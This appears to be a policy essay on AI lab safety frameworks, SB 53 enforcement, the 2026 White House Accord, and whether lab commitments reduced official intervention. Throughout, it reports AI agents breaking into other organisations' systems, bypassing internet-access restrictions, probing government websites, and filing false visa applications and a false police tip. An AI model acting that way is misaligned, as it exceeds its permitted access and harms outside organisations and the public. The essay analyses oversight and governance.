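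OpenAI did have some protection in place: it had been monitoring its internal models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring system reviewed the model's actions after it had taken them, and OpenAI conceded that this wasn't enough to prevent harm the way a full set of safeguards should.

If the case reached court, OpenAI's good faith would help it with only part of the claim. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework. If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, a judge could therefore find a violation even while accepting that OpenAI sincerely believed it was complying.

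No official finding has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Associated Press account of California's November lawsuit mentions no claim under SB 53. The attorney general may have thought OpenAI's reading was right, or too reasonable to challenge, or he may have had other priorities. His office was still building its AI expertise at the time, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

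Even a clear victory for the state might not have changed much. Model Republic put OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so a $1 million penalty would be roughly like $1 to someone with $730,000. A finding that the company had broken its own safety policy would probably have hurt it more. In the meantime, OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework, which would clarify the rule by confirming the narrower reading.

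### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

Other labs could learn from the dispute to promise less. Suppose Larkfield promises thirty days of outside testing and allows only ten. The attorney general could probably prove the breach, say nine times in ten. If Larkfield had promised "appropriate" testing, he might succeed one time in ten. The vague wording would then save Larkfield $800,000 in expected penalties for each breach if the penalty is $1 million, and $80 million if it is $100 million. A larger penalty therefore gives Larkfield more reason to keep a specific promise it has already made, but also more reason to avoid making one. Even a careful lab might choose vague wording to protect itself against honest mistakes.

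Deception law creates the same incentive, because the FTC doesn't usually pursue claims so general that no reasonable customer would rely on them. A company that says it "cares deeply about safety" risks much less than one that promises to run a particular test.

Two cases described by Model Republic show how much the wording matters. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the rule contained a number. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google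 said its evaluations of the earlier model still applied and that it had done additional safety tests. Google's critics may be right that this was a meaningful change, but that would be much harder to prove.

The best evidence that legal duties encourage vagueness comes from Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Model Republic says this document is much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. If this account is right, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, or to justify dropping it two months later.

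The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and there is a more generous explanation for why a lab would keep two documents. A lab may promise more than the law requires only if an honest mistake won't lead to a lawsuit, and a separate voluntary document lets it experiment with ambitious promises. But a regulator then shouldn't treat SB 53 as a reason to give the voluntary document more weight.

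#### Setting a legal minimum

Legislators can limit the problem by deciding what every framework must contain. SB 53 does this only lightly, since a lab must describe its approach to each of the ten subjects but can choose almost any approach. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. New York requires detail, which should make an empty answer harder to defend, and its new office can require labs to report more.

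Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require labs to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through other organisations' security. This requirement would leave labs less room for vague wording. It would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI wouldn't fall behind by accepting it.

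The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. He has a point, since Anthropic found that some of the safety rules it wrote in 2023 were poor a year later, and a legislature would have taken longer to correct them. But this is a better argument against writing a particular test into law than against requiring labs to monitor their models, since monitoring is likely to remain useful however the technology develops.

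#### Letting someone else write the standards

Accounting offers another solution. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body of experts supervised by the SEC, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies, so the companies don't write their own. Without an arrangement of this kind, audits may achieve little. If Larkfield's framework were thin, an auditor in Illinois could correctly report that the company had followed it and still tell the public almost nothing about whether its models were safe.

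Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would decide what results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve and check them. California's SB 813 started from a similar idea. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, it would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or damage. That would have given labs a strong reason to meet specific standards, but could also have left victims without compensation if the certifier was careless.

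Certifiers and auditors need supervision too, because a lab that can choose between them may pick the most lenient. The version of California's AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Bills can change a great deal before they become law, as SB 53 did, so these early versions are a better guide to the ideas behind the two measures than to their final terms.

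A standards body for AI would also need someone with the power to overrule it, as the SEC can overrule the accounting board. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the expertise to write demanding tests for the body they are planning, but if they controlled it, each would still be helping to write its own rules, now with its main rivals.

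## Did commitments reduce interventions during the AI incidents of 2026?

By the start of 2026 all the large American labs had published safety frameworks, so the incidents that year can help show whether such promises spare labs from outside intervention. During training and tests, AI agents at several labs got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed cases. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents.

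### Who acted, and was there a rule?

| Date (2026) | Who did what | How public was it? | Had a published rule foretold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI restricted work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, because it might have reached the Critical level for hacking | OpenAI announced it at once | Yes |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold | OpenAI announced the pause afterwards | Partly |
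| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Anthropic published a post | No known threshold |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities | OpenAI announced it | Yes |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | Public | No |
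| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models | OpenAI announced it | No known threshold |
| 28 September | OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests | OpenAI announced it | Only in general terms |
| 30 September | The FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | Weeks after it had begun | No AI rule, but existing consumer law |
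| 9 October | A White House task force told AI companies that they must report incidents | Public statement | No |
| 14 October | The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Journalists reported it the next day | No AI rule, but existing consumer law |

There was also an inquiry in Australia, and several American states took legal action. Only two of the ten acts in the table followed directly from a published threshold, and both concerned Astra.

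### Did OpenAI follow its own threshold?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a goal. For a model at this level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

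On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), shows that it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new, stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development, as the framework required, but OpenAI had promised to halt it.

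OpenAI could defend this on the wording. It hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the halt was to last only until it had specified the safeguards. If it wrote down its new standards the same day, it could arguably carry on at once. On that reading, though, the strictest rule in the framework requires OpenAI only to write a document, not to stop anything for long. A better defence is that the framework also requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Continuing only the work that met stricter controls is a reasonable way to provide those safeguards.

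The restrictions slowed OpenAI's research. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The delay was also short. On the day of the first announcement, Altman wrote that the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long". *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that he still wanted to make it generally available. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four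 days earlier.

OpenAI made all of these judgments itself. It published some evidence, including tests in which people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison can't show how much of this improvement came from the delay, or whether 91.5% is enough for a model this capable.

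OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without the framework, because the Hugging Face attack had put the company under heavy pressure only weeks before. But Astra had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI restricted it because of test results, the day after concluding that it might be Critical. A company responding only to bad publicity would have had less reason to do that. Yet in February, when there was a question about how the same framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI chose the reading that required fewer safeguards, whereas by August it was willing to act on the mere possibility that a model was Critical. OpenAI may have been following the evidence, since Astra was a much more capable model, or it may have read its own rule more strictly because more people were watching.

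### Were the planned pauses less surprising?

If published thresholds help outsiders predict what a lab will do, the restrictions on Astra should have caused less surprise and argument than the pauses labs improvised.

Most experts welcomed the restrictions of 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Nick Mo, who runs a security company, objected that freely downloadable models already had similar abilities, so restricting legitimate customers would only make defence harder. John Strand, who later welcomed METR's arrival at Anthropic, thought labs had shown repeatedly that they couldn't police themselves. He pointed out that they had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards. None of the critics quoted in the article accused OpenAI of acting arbitrarily.

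The training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August is harder to classify. OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, and said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Altman presented the pause as something OpenAI had "always said" it would do if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. That fairly summarizes the company's general position, but nobody could have predicted from it that OpenAI would stop one kind of training for two weeks.

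Anthropic had reached a different conclusion a few days earlier, saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Then on 31 August it disclosed that it had halted some of its own evaluations and training. The two positions may be compatible, since a lab can stop a risky exercise without stopping work on a model. But without a common threshold, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was too cautious or Anthropic was not cautious enough.

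OpenAI's September pause caused more confusion. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition outsiders could not check.

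The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case. OpenAI had promised not to release a dangerous model without sufficient safeguards, so cancelling the release was consistent with its framework. But on 1 September it had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intended. An official who relied on that description would not have expected the next version to fail its safety tests within the month.

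The thresholds made OpenAI's decisions easier to explain and check. It is less clear that they prevented disputes. People rarely complain that a lab has broken its promise by being too careful, so they may have welcomed the August decision more for what OpenAI decided than for the rule behind it. The same framework had led to a bitter argument in February, when critics thought OpenAI had done too little.

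The rule may also be different next time. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework now that its models were reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some change was sensible, because most of the framework dated from 2023 and the attack had exposed risks during testing that the framework had handled poorly. But a regulator who had just seen OpenAI respond to one Critical model couldn't assume that it would respond the same way to another.

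OpenAI has also created a rule for when its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This could prevent a great deal of harm, but the rule may lead to many pauses that are never announced, so outsiders who count only announced pauses could miss its effect.

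### The investigators came anyway

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. Walker reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites a person familiar with the investigation who said the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify.

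Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, said the labs were calling for restraint to frighten Americans into demanding rules that would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. If he meant it, a lab's promises to be careful and requests for regulation may have made him trust it less.

State officials also intervened. Walker reports that on 28 September, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary court order against OpenAI because he thought its safety measures were too weak. A group of state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California sued it in November.

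The White House intervened on 9 October, after Anthropic reported that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced five days earlier, told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help anyone it had harmed. It told every other AI company that reporting such incidents was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the task force didn't say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

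Late that evening, Anthropic published a report confirming several of the incidents. The task force may have sped up publication, but Anthropic had contacted the government first and might have published anyway.

### A pledge in place of regulation

The White House had tried a different approach ten days earlier. On 29 September Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four measures that each company agreed to take:

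- Use internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all of this.

The Accord is not legally enforceable and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, but sets no date for doing so.

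Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the Accord with a June order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Both were voluntary, but the government was to do some of the checking under the June order, while under the Accord the companies would do it themselves or hire someone.

#### The case for and against

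Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought the Accord should give people more confidence that each lab's technology would work as intended. He said it mattered that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of checks (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Trump's main concern was that rules would hold back an industry he considers essential to beating China. The Los Angeles Times describes a San Francisco investment event where company founders and investors expected the government's hands-off approach to bring higher profits.

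The strongest argument for the Accord may be speed. Illinois law will require independent audits, but only from 2028. If the signatories keep to the timetable they later agreed to, they will have outside auditors at least a year earlier.

Critics doubted that the Accord would change much. Walker notes that the companies had agreed to do roughly what they were already doing. They had no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

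Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the FTC, told the Associated Press that the pledges made to President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and reports. She said self-regulation has consistently failed to make companies behave responsibly. Wang and colleagues gave those earlier pledges poor scores, but the scores suggest patchy compliance more than complete failure. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could pressure both their internal teams and the evaluators they hired. The White House didn't directly answer when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor compliance.

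#### The dates agreed in December

The Accord had no deadlines for nine weeks, until task force members and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. CNA (2026) lists them, citing a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
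| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord, though they promised only to "aim" for this |

These dates make the Accord much easier to check. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask Meta who its auditor is. The dates also bring the Accord closer to meeting Floridi's criteria for a promise that isn't empty, because named companies now have specific duties and a timetable, although binding rules still have no timetable.

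The order of the deadlines is odd, however. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so in January they may have little to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so it could meet every deadline and obligation with a weak standard, a lenient auditor and a cursory board review. The lack of penalties matters less, because such a company wouldn't be breaking the Accord, and so even a heavy fine for breaking it wouldn't make the company safer.

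### Did the promises spare the labs anything?

Suppose officials intervened nine times in response to the year's incidents. If they would have intervened fourteen times without the labs' commitments, the commitments prevented five interventions. If they would have intervened nine times, the commitments made no difference, and if six, the commitments caused three. Nobody can observe 2026 without the commitments, so the evidence for each possibility is indirect.

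#### The promises prevented interventions

Astra is the best example. OpenAI restricted its model before any official publicly asked it to, so nobody had to order a delay. But it isn't certain that anyone would have ordered one, because the federal centre that tests models can't block a release, and the Trump administration had shown little interest in giving it that power.

The Accord may have spared the labs new rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks at its first official meeting on 15 October, but didn't discuss any new laws or regulations. Voluntary programmes had a similar effect on officials in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Here, though, the officials had opposed regulation long before the Accord, so they hardly needed it to dissuade them. Trump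 repealed Biden's order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, and in December 2025 he signed another order aimed at blocking state rules.

#### They had no effect

The timing of the FTC's investigation supports this view. It started before the best-known incident became public, continued while OpenAI was pausing its own work, and came to light the day after the Accord. The labs' promises don't seem to have prompted the investigation, and it didn't end when they showed restraint. Officials may just have been reacting to alarming news. Florida's attorney general relied on press reports of security incidents when he went to court, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC issued its demands amid mounting public concern.

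The restrictions on Astra are harder to explain this way, because OpenAI cited a specific rule and applied it to a model that had harmed nobody. But the labs' frameworks may have made them somewhat more careful in 2026 without preventing any official investigations.

#### They gave outsiders something to invoke

The task force's statement of 9 October is the clearest sign of this. In it, the task force said companies had to report incidents because of a "memorandum of understanding" between Trump and the labs, presumably the Accord, and told them to honour their obligations. But the Accord's four measures concern internal controls, and none requires a company to report anything to the government.

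Other outsiders relied more closely on the labs' own statements. Nolan described in February how the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its conduct and accused the company of breaking California law. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests it wanted to know what the labs had told customers about safety, and a company that has said nothing is harder to accuse of deception.

This evidence is also limited, because the FTC would ask for marketing materials in almost any consumer protection case. Without the Accord, the White House would probably have made the same demands in response to 20 false visa applications and justified them differently.

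The last two possibilities fit officials' behaviour better than the first. The promises may have replaced an order to delay Astra, but there is no sign that they put off any investigation. Extra interventions count against the idea that promises reduce the need to act, at least while labs are still having serious incidents. They aren't necessarily a bad result, though, since a promise that helps outsiders catch a real failure makes the public safer.

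### What evidence would settle it?

Researchers could compare how officials treated similar incidents at labs with different commitments. The first comparison doesn't suggest that better policies protect labs from intervention. The FTC's first reported demands went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose frameworks the Future of Life Institute had graded highest, although Meta had also disclosed that one of its models had got into another organisation's system. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more incidents, perhaps partly because they looked harder. A fair comparison would match incidents by how much harm they did and how they came to light.

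Internal records would be more direct evidence. Minutes from early August might show whether OpenAI's leaders wanted to keep training Astra but slowed down because of the framework, or had already decided to slow down and cited the framework afterwards. Officials' emails could show whether anyone had prepared an order and dropped it because they trusted the company. The FTC may obtain some of the labs' records, but the public may never see them.

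The Accord's deadlines will provide another test. Suppose one signatory hires an auditor on time and another misses the date by three months. If both then have similar incidents and officials leave only the first alone, its promise has probably earned it some trust. If officials treat both the same, the Accord isn't affecting their decisions. If they investigate the second and cite the missed deadline, they are using the Accord as a standard to enforce. Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI but haven't signed, could also serve as a comparison.

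Researchers would also have to compare the number of interventions with the number of incidents. If 10 known incidents one year lead to 4 interventions, and 40 the next year lead to 10, interventions have more than doubled, but the share of incidents that led to one has fallen from 40% to 25%. That could mean officials had come to trust the labs, or that they were overwhelmed. And if labs start reporting small incidents because of the task force's demands, the share will fall even if nothing else has changed.

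One year of evidence isn't enough to separate these effects, because too much changed at once in 2026. Models became far better at hacking, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, OpenAI began rewriting its framework, and new state laws took effect. The same handful of labs also faced the same few officials throughout. There is no agreed measure of how safe the labs were before and after, so we can't compare interventions at the same level of safety. Some consequences will also take a long time to appear. The task force's work runs into February 2027, and the FTC's investigation could last for years. Eight years passed between the FTC's first case against Facebook and the large settlement the company paid over its record of breaches.
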